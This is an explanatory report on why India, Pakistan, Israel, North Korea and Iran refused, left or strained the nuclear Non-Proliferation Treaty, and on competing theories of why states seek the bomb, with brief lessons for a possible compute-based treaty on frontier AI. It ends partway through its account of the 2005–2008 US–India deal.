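# Why some states refused or left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and what this predicts for AI agreements

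## What did the Non-Proliferation Treaty offer, and which states refused it?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. It opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and came into force on 5 March 1970. The treaty let five states that had already tested a bomb keep their weapons, and they promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Every other member promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026) lists 191 parties, including North Korea, whose withdrawal in 2003 remains legally contested. India, Pakistan and Israel, which all have nuclear weapons, never joined. Iran is still a member, after more than two decades of dispute over its nuclear programme.

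Governments negotiated the treaty because they expected many more states to acquire nuclear weapons. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s; today nine states have nuclear weapons. Carl Robichaud, a grantmaker in nuclear security, writes in the magazine Asterisk that the United States and the Soviet Union then tacitly cooperated to slow the spread, and that serious talks began in Geneva in 1965.

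### What members had to promise

The treaty has eleven short articles (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). In Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help or encourage any other state to make them. In Article II, the other parties promise not to receive nuclear weapons, make them or seek help in making them. Both articles also cover "other nuclear explosive devices", so a state can't escape the ban by saying its device is for a peaceful use such as digging canals. India made a similar claim in 1974, when it described its first test as a peaceful nuclear explosion.

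Article IX of the treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China met that test, and no other state can qualify unless the date is changed. Israel would not qualify even if it had finished a device in 1966, because the definition requires an explosion. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance* lists four states outside the treaty: India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan, which became independent only in 2011. These states could join only as non-nuclear-weapon states, so India, Israel and Pakistan would have to give up their weapons. Changing the date would require an amendment, and any of the five nuclear-weapon states could block it, because Article VIII requires approval from a majority of all parties,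 including all five.

Article III requires non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material is not going into weapons. The treaty does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept them.

Inspectors concentrate on nuclear material because it is the hard part of making a bomb. Natural uranium contains only 0.7 per cent of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. According to the introductory guide in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026 Part I* (2026), most power reactors run on uranium at 3 to 5 per cent, and the nuclear powers probably use 10 to 25 kilograms at over 90 per cent in each weapon. The same plant can produce both. Making a kilogram at 13.5 per cent from natural uranium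 takes as much effort as making a kilogram at 90 per cent from 13.5 per cent stock, and each kilogram at 90 per cent requires several kilograms of that stock. A state with a large store of partly enriched uranium has therefore already done most of the enrichment work for a weapon.

Plutonium, the other route to a bomb, forms inside any uranium-fuelled reactor. A chemical process called reprocessing separates it from the used fuel, and about 5 to 8 kilograms is enough for a simple device. Here too, the civil and military processes look alike. To get weapons-grade plutonium, an operator takes the fuel out after two to six months instead of leaving it in to generate power.

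The safeguards that early signatories accepted were fairly light and had a large gap. Under a basic agreement, a state declares its own materials and sites, and the IAEA inspects what the state has declared. In the 1990s the agency learned that Iraq had run a covert weapons programme and that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium while they were treaty members. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. The protocol now has 144 adherents by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' count, but no state deciding whether to sign the treaty in 1968 was being asked to accept inspections that strong.

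They also kept the right to withdraw. Article X lets any party leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to all other parties and to the UN Security Council, and state what the events are. The withdrawing state decides for itself whether those events justify leaving, and the article gives the Council no power to refuse. The text does not require a departing state to return the reactors, fuel or know-how it obtained as a member. Only North Korea has invoked the article.

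### How firm the inducements were

In return, non-nuclear-weapon states got access to civil nuclear technology, a disarmament pledge from the nuclear-weapon states, and an assurance about their security.

The technology was the most solid of these. Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. It names no supplier or quantity, but the United States had been sharing civil nuclear facilities through its Atoms for Peace programme since the 1950s. The right covers enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful purposes, although the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that a country can run a nuclear energy programme without doing either at home.

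Civil nuclear technology was a weak inducement to join the treaty because states could get it without joining. Article III forbids members to sell nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material comes under safeguards. Suppliers long read this as covering only the goods they sold. A state outside the treaty could therefore buy a reactor, accept inspections of that reactor, and carry out uninspected nuclear work elsewhere. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporting states formed after India's 1974 test, began to require safeguards on a buyer's entire nuclear programme only in 1992. For the treaty's first two decades, a government that refused to join lost little nuclear trade beyond what it would have lost anyway by testing a bomb.

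The disarmament pledge was much weaker. Article VI commits every party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race at an early date and on nuclear disarmament. It sets no deadline or numerical target, so a party can negotiate in good faith for decades without scrapping a warhead. The United States and the Soviet Union still had some 57,000 nuclear weapons at the end of the Cold War, according to Asterisk. By January 2025 the total for all nine armed states was 12,241, according to an estimate by SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, reported in The Jakarta Post's *'Looming' risk of nuclear arms race, UN proliferation meeting hears* (2026). This very large cut came through separate deals between Washington and Moscow and the end of their rivalry, and the last of those deals expired in February 2026. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, written after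 the third review conference in a row to end without consensus, argues that none of the treaty's five recognized nuclear-weapon states can credibly claim to comply with Article VI. A government that doubted the pledge in 1968 was right to do so, at least as a promise to eliminate nuclear weapons.

Security was the weakest part of the offer, but for a state with a dangerous neighbour it was the most important part. The treaty's operative articles contain no promise to protect anyone. As a substitute, the UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 255 (1968)* on 19 June 1968, twelve days before the treaty opened for signature. The resolution "welcomes the intention expressed by certain States" to provide or support immediate assistance to a non-nuclear-weapon member of the treaty that suffers, or is threatened with, nuclear attack. Welcoming this intention did not oblige any state to help, and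 the assurance did not cover conventional invasion. Help was also to come "in accordance with the Charter", which in practice meant going through the Council, where any permanent member, including a nuclear-armed attacker or its patron, could veto action.

The resolution passed by ten votes to none, with Algeria, Brazil, France, India and Pakistan abstaining. None of those five governments joined the treaty before the 1990s, and India and Pakistan never did. The vote shows that India and Pakistan were unimpressed by the assurance before the treaty opened. It does not prove that a better assurance would have won over the five governments, whose reasons differed.

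In 1968, members of the two Cold War alliances had much firmer protection from outside the treaty. They had security guarantees, meaning promises by a stronger state to defend a weaker one, often backed by foreign troops stationed on their soil. The Asterisk essay describes these arrangements as transactional, with NATO or the Soviet Union protecting states that gave up their own nuclear ambitions. Signing the NPT did not bring such a guarantee to a state that lacked one. Signing was therefore a much smaller sacrifice for West Germany, which had an American army on its territory, than for a country that expected to fight alone.

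### The states that refused, left or stayed on the edge

Many states refused the treaty at first. France and China, both entitled to join as nuclear-weapon states, stayed out until 1992. Several states with active weapons programmes also refused initially, and the Asterisk essay names Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa among them. It describes the early treaty as "more signal than barrier". Membership grew from 46 to 91 states by the first review conference in 1975. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa joined during the 1990s, South Africa after dismantling six finished warheads. India, Israel and Pakistan remain outside the treaty, and membership went wrong for two states that did join.

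| State | Relation to the treaty | First test or presumed first weapon | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Never signed | Test in 1974 | Outside; nuclear-armed |
| Pakistan | Never signed | Tests in 1998 | Outside; nuclear-armed |
| Israel | Never signed | Presumed weapon in 1967; no acknowledged test | Outside; nuclear-armed but undeclared |
| North Korea | Joined 1985; announced withdrawal 2003 | Test in 2006 | Withdrawal contested; nuclear-armed |
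| Iran | Signed 1968; ratified 1970 | None | Member; found in non-compliance with safeguards in 2025 |

Iran's entry may soon be out of date. The IAEA has reported Iran to the Security Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). On 23 November 2026 a senior Iranian parliamentarian, Azizi, said that several bills on leaving the treaty were ready and awaited a decision from the authorities, according to RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026).

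The states often said to have "defied the NPT" differ in ways that matter legally and practically. India, Pakistan and Israel are holdouts, meaning states that never join an agreement that others want them to join. Because they never signed, their arsenals break no promise under the treaty. North Korea is the only case of withdrawal, which is a formal exit from an agreement, whether or not other members accept the form it takes. Other members dispute North Korea's exit. It had taken on obligations under the treaty and had the standing of a member for 18 years before it announced that it was leaving.

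Breakout is a rapid move from permitted activity to a forbidden capability. A state can attempt it openly or secretly, with or without first leaving the treaty. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq, still a member of the treaty, started a crash effort to turn safeguarded reactor fuel into a bomb, but the Gulf War ended the attempt within months. Breakout time is how long such a move would take from a given starting point, and inspections are useful largely to the extent that they give other states warning within that time.

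That time depends on a state's latent capability, meaning the materials, equipment and skills that would let it build a weapon soon after deciding to. Many states have some of this capability because they run advanced nuclear industries. A government is hedging when it keeps the capability on purpose and puts off deciding whether to use it. Iran is the standard example, but its government says its programme is peaceful, so calling it a hedger means inferring its intent from its enrichment work and the secret weapons programme it was caught running. Article IV makes hedging hard to punish because a member can enrich uranium and be, in the Asterisk essay's phrase, "a screw's turn from assembling a weapon" while staying within its obligations.

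### What an AI agreement might ask

No binding international treaty limits frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, though researchers have drafted some and OpenAI's founders have suggested that the world will probably need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". The most discussed terms resemble Articles II and III. Governments would promise that nobody on their territory trains a model with more than an agreed amount of compute, counted in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run. They would also declare their large data centres and let inspectors check what the chips there are doing. The Asterisk essay argues for basing an agreement on compute because it is most likely the limiting factor in AI, much as enriched uranium and plutonium are for bombs, and because the server clusters are big enough to locate and observe.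 It concedes that observers would find it hard to tell harmful uses of those clusters from harmless ones. Uranium enriched to 90 per cent, by contrast, strongly suggests a weapon. A state that accepted these terms would be giving up a technology with large civilian and military value, and letting foreigners into some of its most sensitive buildings, in exchange for whatever the agreement offered. The nuclear record offers evidence about which governments would refuse that trade outright, accept it and later leave, or sign while keeping the chips and engineers for a breakout.

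## What explanations are given for why states seek the bomb?

A government that wants nuclear weapons, or wants to keep the option of building them, has a reason to refuse a treaty that forbids them. Most governments never wanted either strongly enough to act. In *Nuclear Politics* (2016), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro count ten states that have built the bomb, including South Africa. More than a dozen others ran nuclear programmes with a military side but stopped before building a bomb.

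For decades, most American officials and scholars believed that states seek the bomb when they face a serious military threat that they can't meet in any other way. In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (1996) argued that this explains many cases but not all. He offered two other explanations, domestic politics and norms, and scholars still dispute how much each of the three explains.

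### Security

One explanation is that states seek the bomb because no world government protects them from one another. A state whose rival gets the bomb needs a deterrent. A strong state can build its own, while a weak one can rely on a nuclear-armed ally but can't be sure the ally would risk its own cities. Each new arsenal threatens another state, so the weapons spread in a chain, from the United States to the Soviet Union, then to China, India and Pakistan. On this view, states hold back when the threat fades or an ally protects them from it.

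If a state wants the bomb for security, it should decide to build one soon after a threat appears, its armed forces should be planning how to use it, and its government should be looking hard for a protector in the meantime. It counts against this explanation if the programme began before the threat or sat idle for years after it, or if equally threatened neighbours abstained. Sagan complains that scholars have often skipped these checks. They take leaders' word for their motives, although any leader would rather claim to have served the nation, or they start from the decision and work backwards to a threat that "must" have caused it.

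The policy that follows from this explanation is to keep alliance guarantees credible, including the threat to use nuclear weapons first. The NPT also helps, because a state that would like to be the only nuclear power in its region will usually accept a region with no nuclear powers, provided it gets warning of cheating. Under this explanation, the disarmament pledge in Article VI hardly matters, since keeping it would not make a threatened state any safer.

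### Domestic politics

A bomb usually benefits some people within a country, whether or not it benefits the country as a whole. Sagan names three groups: the nuclear energy establishment, parts of the armed forces, and politicians who expect the bomb to win them votes. In his account, scientists propose the project because it is exciting and brings money to their laboratories. They find sponsors in the military, and together they play up foreign dangers and play down the cost until the government agrees. Weapons programmes are then "solutions looking for a problem", and foreign threats mainly give supporters an opportunity to get them approved.

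Sagan's best example is India's 1974 test. The defence minister learned of it only ten days beforehand and the foreign minister only 48 hours, which is odd if the purpose was military. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi was in deep political trouble at the time, and public support for her rose by a third in the following month. Sagan admits that nobody has firm evidence of why she approved the test. The South African evidence is stronger. Scientists there tested a scale model of a device in May 1974, well over a year before the Cuban intervention in Angola that the country's president later cited as a reason for the programme. Their first device was also too big for an aircraft to deliver.

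If soldiers, diplomats and rival parties quickly agreed to seek a bomb after an enemy tested one, that would count against this explanation. Sagan concedes a larger weakness, which is that nobody has worked out when such coalitions form and win. Very few countries with reactors have a bomb, though nearly all of them have scientists who would welcome a bigger budget.

Sagan thinks outsiders have some influence, though limited, over another country's internal quarrels. Lenders could deduct the estimated cost of suspect nuclear research from a country's loans, and foreign governments could publicise what a bomb really costs or fund other work for the scientists. The NPT also creates officials whose careers depend on it. Article VI matters more under this explanation than under the security one, because campaigners for a bomb can cite the great powers' reliance on nuclear weapons when arguing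 with opponents at home.

### Norms and prestige

Sagan suggests that governments can want nuclear weapons as a mark of the kind of country they lead, just as some very poor countries run a national airline because their leaders believe that a modern state has one. What counts as a mark of standing can change, largely because of powerful states. In the 1960s, testing a nuclear weapon admitted a country to the "nuclear club". By the 1990s, after 25 years of the NPT, a new nuclear state would have been grouped with Iraq and North Korea, and Sagan thinks this helped persuade Ukraine to give up the Soviet weapons on its soil.

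France is the main case for prestige as a reason to build. The French government started secret weapons research in December 1954 and found money for a prototype in May 1955. Both steps came before the Suez crisis of 1956, when American and Soviet pressure forced France to abandon an invasion of Egypt. The usual explanation is that France sought the bomb because it lost faith in American protection after this crisis. Britain also had to leave Egypt, even though it already had the bomb. West Germany, Italy, Sweden and several other capable European states faced a Soviet threat at least as serious and did not build. President Charles de Gaulle told a strategist who had sent him a book on nuclear doctrine that the only important question was whether France would remain France.

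Prestige is a poor explanation for a bomb that a government hides, because a weapon has to be known about to raise a country's standing. Where prestige is a motive, Sagan advises offering other sources of it, such as permanent Security Council seats for Japan, Germany and India on condition that they stay non-nuclear. He also advises the nuclear powers to make visible progress on disarmament and to stop treating first use as normal. This conflicts with the security advice, because an American threat to use nuclear weapons first may reassure an ally but also shows other governments that great powers make nuclear threats.

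### Ruling coalitions and leaders

Two later theories address which governments will want the bomb, the weakest point of the domestic explanation. Etel Solingen argues that ruling coalitions that depend on exports, foreign investment and open markets tend to avoid nuclear weapons, because a bomb brings isolation and frightens investors. Coalitions that rely on protected industry and a large military sector have less to lose. She allows that an outward-looking government may still want a bomb if inward-looking neighbours are seeking one, or may keep one it inherited.

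Debs and Monteiro object to Solingen's account because inward-looking governments in Egypt, Iraq and Libya never built a weapon, while those in China, Pakistan and North Korea did. The objection is only partly fair, because Iraq certainly tried. Its failure weakens Solingen's account as a guide to which states succeed, but leaves it largely intact as an explanation of which states want the bomb. South Korea is harder to reconcile with the objection, since it did not follow when its inward-looking northern neighbour armed itself in the 2000s.

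In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation*, Jacques Hymans (2006) asks why any state builds the bomb, given that many could and few have. Hymans argues that the consequences are so hard to foresee that leaders can't decide by calculation and instead rely on their picture of the nation. The book's second chapter, *Leaders' national identity conceptions and nuclear choices*, sorts these pictures in two ways. The first is whether the leader sees the nation as naturally opposed to some other country or as competing with it within a wider community that includes both. The second is whether the leader thinks the nation is naturally that country's equal or better, or bound to fall short. A leader who sees the other country as a natural enemy and the nation as at least its equal is an "oppositional nationalist". Such a leader feels fear because of the enmity and pride because of the sense of rank,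 and the two together lead the leader to regard the bomb as a necessity.

In his book's conclusion, Hymans reports that leaders' views of their nation and its enemies separated those who felt they had to have the bomb from those who did not in France, Australia, Argentina and India. Debs and Monteiro reply that a leader's sense of threat must come partly from real enemies and their armies. A fair test would use what leaders said about the nation before they faced the nuclear decision, because a leader who has already ordered a bomb has a strong reason to portray another country as a natural enemy.

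### Wanting the bomb and being able to get it

Debs and Monteiro return to security as the explanation, but also consider the states that would rather stop the programme. In their theory, a state needs both willingness and opportunity to build a bomb. It is willing when the security it would gain from a bomb outweighs the cost of the programme. That gain is larger when the threat is greater, and smaller when the state already has strong conventional forces or an ally that reliably protects its interests. Its opportunity depends on its enemies, who can attack before the weapon is ready and have reason to do so when a war would harm them less than living with the finished bomb.

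A weak state therefore has more to gain from the bomb, but its enemies can also attack more easily to stop it from getting one. A threatened state gets the bomb only if it is strong compared with its enemies, or if it has an ally powerful enough to deter an attack but not reliable enough to make the bomb unnecessary. States that face no threat don't try, for the reason given by an admiral who was Brazil's navy minister from 1979 to 1984: "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats."

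The theory implies that a protector can stop a weak ally's programme by threatening to abandon the ally, which could not finish the bomb alone. A strong ally would carry on regardless, so the protector has to offer it more protection or accept that it will get the bomb. Debs and Monteiro argue that export controls mostly make the bomb more expensive rather than prevent it, because a state that fears for its survival will spend a great deal.

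A single bomb built by an unthreatened state, or by a weak state with no protector, would refute their theory, and they say neither has ever happened. This record is impressive, but the theory's terms leave room for judgement. They hold that a protected state builds a bomb only if its ally is unreliable or does not share all its security aims. France, a close American ally, must then have had aims that Washington did not share. De Gaulle's wish for a world role would count as such an aim, but Sagan would call it a desire for prestige.

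How a state goes about it is a separate matter. Vipin Narang (2016), in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, sets three other routes beside hedging:

- Sprinting is an open dash for the weapon.
- Hiding is a secret one.
- Sheltered pursuit relies on a powerful patron that tolerates the programme or shields it.

Narang later split hedging into three kinds, according to the Arms Control Association's review of *Seeking the Bomb*. A review from NDU Press (2024) describes the theory as a decision tree, with yes-or-no questions about security threats, defence treaties, agreement at home, vulnerability to intervention and superpower protection. Each route can fail differently. For example, a state that hides its programme fails if it is exposed, and a state sheltered by a superpower is in trouble if that superpower stops protecting it.

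### Farago's defence of the security explanation

Niv Farago (2025), in *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, argues that domestic politics and norms cannot replace security as an explanation, because security concerns determine how domestic disputes are resolved and which norms governments obey. Farago re-examines Sagan's own cases, beginning with India, where leaders argued for years but China's bomb and the failure to obtain satisfactory guarantees settled the matter. South Africa's military took over the programme and redesigned the device once the threat in Angola appeared. Ukraine gave up its weapons only with written security assurances. Farago also adds two cases. Iran's clerics revived the nuclear programme during the war with Iraq, although their supreme leader considered the bomb un-Islamic. North Korea's leader overrode his generals' objections in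 1994 and agreed to freeze the programme.

A defender of Sagan could agree with much of this, since Sagan wrote that security best explains the largest number of cases and claimed only that different cases have different causes. Farago also accepts that domestic battles help explain India's delay. In Farago's account of Argentina, defeat in the Falklands brought down the military government, and the change of government then eased the country's foreign relations, so the domestic political change came before the improvement in security.

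The more serious reply is that Farago defines security too broadly. South Africa's white government destroyed its bombs and burned the records shortly before it lost power. Sagan reads this as fear of who would inherit them, and Farago calls the same fear a security imperative. For North Korea, Farago defines security as avoiding economic collapse and keeping the Kim family in power. With a definition that broad, an analyst can work backwards from almost any decision to a security motive, which Sagan warned against. Building a bomb and trading one away both confirm the explanation, and it is hard to imagine a decision that would not.

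Iran best supports Farago's argument, because the threat there was a foreign army using chemical weapons and the policy changed against the supreme leader's stated principles. The cases suggest that a serious outside threat is close to necessary for a state to finish a bomb, while domestic politics and prestige better explain when a state acts and why some threatened states never do. Farago warns Washington that neither democracy nor respect for the treaty will reliably restrain a frightened ally, and that warning holds despite the dispute over causes. In an April 2023 poll, more than 56 per cent of South Koreans wanted their country to have its own bomb.

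### Signs of each motive

States usually have several motives for seeking the bomb at once, so a single sign proves little. What a government gave up and the order of events are better evidence of its motives than its speeches. The technical capacity to build a bomb is the easiest sign to see but reveals the least about intent. Sagan cites an estimate that about thirty countries could have built a bomb in a crash programme in the mid-1990s.

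| Sign | What it bears on | Counts for it | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nuclear-armed or much stronger rival | Security | Work speeds up soon after the rival's test or a lost war; the armed forces plan for the weapon | Work began before the threat, or idled for years after it |
| A trusted protector | Weakens the security motive, but can shield a programme from attack | A defence treaty, with foreign troops on the ground | The protector has withdrawn troops, wavered in a crisis or rejected some of the state's aims |
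| Complaints of unequal treatment | Norms and prestige | The government gives up aid or trade over the principle, and offers to accept limits that bind everyone | The complaints begin only after inspectors find something |
| A scientific lobby | Domestic politics | Scientists take the case straight to the head of government, and the military hears late | Leaders order the work and the scientists follow |
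| A coalition that lives by trade | Domestic politics, towards restraint | Exporters and banks hold power and fear sanctions | Protected industries and the military hold power |
| A leader who sees a natural enemy and feels at least its equal | National identity | The leader spoke this way long before taking office | The language appears only once the programme needs defending |
| An existing technical base | Opportunity, and a possible source of the lobby | Enrichment or reprocessing beyond what the power stations need | Reactors that run on imported fuel, with neither process at home |

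## Why did India reject the treaty, and what did the 2008 deal with the United States change?

When India refused the treaty, it had a hostile nuclear neighbour, a grievance about its status and a group of scientists who wanted to build nuclear explosives. Its history helps show how much each motive mattered. India is also the only holdout to regain most of the nuclear trade it lost by staying out. A 2008 deal with the United States has let it buy foreign reactors and uranium while keeping its weapons.

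### The search for a guarantee

India lost a border war with China in 1962. During the fighting, Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru asked President Kennedy for 12 squadrons of fighters and two of bombers. An American aircraft carrier was heading for the Bay of Bengal when the war ended, according to Frontline's *The nuclear guarantee episode* (2001). China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964, a few months after Nehru's death. His successor, Lal Bahadur Shastri, publicly refused to build one in response. Drexel's *How Competing Hindu Theologies Drove India's Nuclear Decision-Making* traces this refusal to Gandhi's ideals. Homi Bhabha, the head of the atomic energy programme, pressed him to go further, and Shastri allowed research into "peaceful nuclear explosions".

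Shastri also sought outside protection against nuclear attack, preferably from both superpowers, but without an alliance. India belonged to neither Cold War bloc, and its ambassador in Washington said that this non-alignment ruled out a firm defence agreement with the United States. President Lyndon Johnson had promised "strong support" against nuclear blackmail to any state that did not seek its own weapons, but only in a public statement. India grew more anxious in 1965, when China openly sided with Pakistan in its war with India.

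In 1967 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi sent her secretary, L.K. Jha, to Moscow, Paris, Washington and London. His top-secret report, *Telegram from L.K. Jha, 'Nuclear Security'* (Jha, 1967), shows that India asked for a security guarantee from at least the United States and the Soviet Union. The guarantee had to cover threats as well as attacks, and to apply regardless of the merits of the dispute. After an attack, the guarantors were to act at once and go to the UN Security Council afterwards, so a veto could not have delayed their help.

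Neither superpower agreed. The Soviet draft committed the permanent members of the Security Council in general terms but did not promise that the Soviet Union would act. The revised draft also referred to the NPT, and Jha doubted that Moscow would stay helpful if India refused to sign the treaty. The Americans did not want anything that required new Senate approval. According to Frontline, India never offered a text of its own, but Jha described giving the Americans one that categorically promised to "counter and nullify" a nuclear threat. Moscow rejected that text.

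Jha concluded that India could get a political promise but no legal commitment beyond the UN Charter. But he wrote that if China attacked India in the near future, both superpowers would take the strongest possible action, "guarantee or no guarantee".

A better offer might have kept India from the bomb. *The Making of a 'Ship-to-Mouth' Nuclear Power* (2014), a study of the Johnson administration, blames Washington for being unwilling to do what was needed, partly because officials assumed India would eventually go nuclear anyway. They had considered unusual steps, including scientific cooperation to raise India's prestige and even supplying it with nuclear weapons. But a security guarantee would have met only part of India's objection. In April 1967 Jha told the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, that two things stood in the way of signing the NPT. The first was China, and the second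 was that the treaty seemed likely to curtail India's nuclear technology, which gave the country confidence and prestige.

### The refusal of 1968 and "nuclear apartheid"

By April 1968 the Indian government had decided to reject the treaty, and officials were choosing which arguments to give. *NPT@50*, a study from the New Delhi defence institute IDSA, examines three of their internal papers. M.A. Husain, who had represented India at the negotiations in Geneva, advised against overplaying the Chinese threat. If India stressed it, the nuclear powers might offer more security assurances, and Indians might demand a bomb. India had spent two years seeking a stronger guarantee, but an offer would have been awkward now that the government had decided to reject the treaty.

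Husain also doubted parts of India's public case. He thought the distinction between peaceful and military nuclear explosives "scientifically untenable", and found it hard to justify demanding disarmament in a treaty about the spread of weapons. He still recommended complaining about the nuclear powers' growing arsenals, because the complaint would justify not signing. In *Instructions to India's Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty*, P.N. Haksar (1968), then secretary to the prime minister, told delegates to vote for any amendment that strengthened disarmament and then to explain that it did not go far enough. He added that it was "safe to predict" that no amendment would go far enough. On 12 June 1968 the UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty by 95 votes to four, and India was among 21 states that abstained.

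India objected that the treaty put no limit on the five nuclear powers' arsenals, required only the other members to accept inspections, and barred those members from peaceful nuclear explosions. When the United States offered to carry out such explosions for other countries as a commercial service, Husain called the arrangement "atomic apartheid". Indians later used a similar phrase, "nuclear apartheid", for the broader division between states that may have the bomb and states that may not.

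The best-known version of the argument is *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998) by Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister who ordered that year's nuclear tests. Singh asked why nuclear deterrence would not work for India if it works for Western countries. He pointed out that most countries that accepted the nuclear order either had nuclear weapons or were protected by a country that did. The American nuclear umbrella covered Japan, South Korea and Australia, and he counted only Africa and southern Asia as left out.

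The charge of inequality is correct, since the treaty divides its members into two classes by whether they had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967. The charge's racial overtone fits less well, because China is in the favoured class. Unequal treatment also does not by itself show that India was safer with a bomb, particularly once Pakistan had one too.

India's idealism in 1968 was probably at least partly sincere, although IDSA treats it as a mask for national interest. India had called for an end to nuclear testing in 1954, when it had no programme to protect. Haksar argued for disarmament at length in a secret note to his own prime minister, whom he had no need to deceive, and called Indian nuclear weapons "neither necessary nor desirable". The same note asserted India's right to have them. Officials seem to have believed their complaint about the treaty and also found it useful. They were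 hard to satisfy because the superpowers were unlikely to make any concession that would have resolved it.

### The 1974 test and the suppliers' response

India exploded its first nuclear device on 18 May 1974. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada and the United States had helped supply on the understanding that India would use it only for peaceful purposes. India maintained that the explosion was peaceful and that it had therefore kept its word.

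Squassoni recounts in *The U.S.-Indian Deal and Its Impact* that the United States responded by bringing exporting countries together in the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) to stop other buyers from doing the same. In 1978 Congress barred American nuclear exports to countries that did not accept safeguards on all their nuclear work. India lost its American fuel for the two reactors that an American company had built at Tarapur, near Mumbai. Washington then quietly helped other countries supply the reactors, and France, China and Russia each did so at various times.

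Isolation still held back India's nuclear power programme. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in India*, the country's power reactors had some of the lowest rates of output in the world until the mid-1990s, and India had to develop its own designs. India kept the ability to make weapons without openly deploying any, a posture that Indian strategists called recessed deterrence. Indira Gandhi authorised another test in 1982 or 1983 and then cancelled it.

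### The road to the 1998 tests

Two events in the 1990s put pressure on this middle course. In 1995, when the NPT's initial 25-year term ended, its members extended it indefinitely. In 1996 negotiators completed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT), which can come into force only when 44 named countries, including India, have ratified it. Singh argued that the extension made the five powers' weapons permanently legitimate and that the 44-country clause was coercion. The clause gave India a veto over the treaty and put no legal duty on it, but guaranteed that other governments would keep pressing India to sign, and signing would have ended its chance to test.

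Prime Minister P.V. Narasimha Rao prepared a test in 1995 and called it off. In 1996, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, leader of the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), ordered tests while heading a government that lasted 12 days, then withdrew the order. He returned to power in March 1998. India tested five devices on 11 and 13 May, and Pakistan followed with tests on 28 and 30 May.

### Which motive mattered most?

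The American scholar George Perkovich's history *India's Nuclear Bomb* (1999) makes the fullest case that security was not India's main motive for seeking the bomb. According to *Nuclear Weapons*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, he argues that two forces pushed India towards the bomb: a desire to overcome the colonial past by mastering the most advanced technology, and a "strategic enclave" of government scientists and their allies in think tanks and the press. Four others held it back: a wish to appear morally better than the great powers, a reluctance to involve the armed forces, the cost, and fear of foreign penalties.

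Perkovich's best evidence is how India made its decisions. Governments kept the armed forces away from nuclear policy, which is strange if the bomb was for fighting or deterring China. In 1998 a handful of BJP leaders ordered the tests without holding the defence review they had promised, though they could have finished it and still tested before the CTBT's expected start in late 1999. Perkovich also claims, according to another review of his book, Sondhi's *The Road to Pokharan*, that the scientists had failed to deliver cheap nuclear power and needed a weapons programme to justify their budgets.

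Critics reply that Perkovich underplays China. Sondhi calls the 1962 war with China India's "childhood trauma" and argues that India's later behaviour makes little sense without it. The National Interest's *The Recent Declassification of India's Secret 'Long Telegram'* cites government papers that show Indian strategists were worried about China in the 1960s, whereas Perkovich describes the scientists as working without a security policy. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* finds that by the 1998 tests Indian leaders had reached a new consensus that the country needed nuclear weapons, so a government led by another party might well have tested sooner or later.

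Singh denied that domestic politics played a part. He argued that a government that only wanted votes could have exploded one simple device, whereas India tested a range of designs. This is weak evidence, because weapons scientists who had waited 24 years would also have wanted to test a range of designs.

The threat from China explains why India wanted to keep the option of a bomb, and so refused to sign the treaty, but it doesn't explain the timing of India's tests well. India took almost ten years to answer China's test and another 24 to test again, and a government that feared for its survival would hardly have waited that long. India's scientists made sure that a device was ready when politicians wanted one in 1974 and 1998. India's sense of unequal treatment did most to shape what it would accept in exchange for restraint. The United States eventually offered something close to what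 India had asked for, which was to be recognized without giving up its weapons.

### How the deal worked

On 18 July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced that they would reopen nuclear trade. Perkovich (2010), in *Global implications of the U.S.-India deal*, describes the motive as mainly strategic. Senior American officials expected rivalry with China and wanted a large, friendly democracy on its border. Bush therefore told his negotiators not to limit India's weapons programme, so they could not demand that India sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty or stop making material for bombs.

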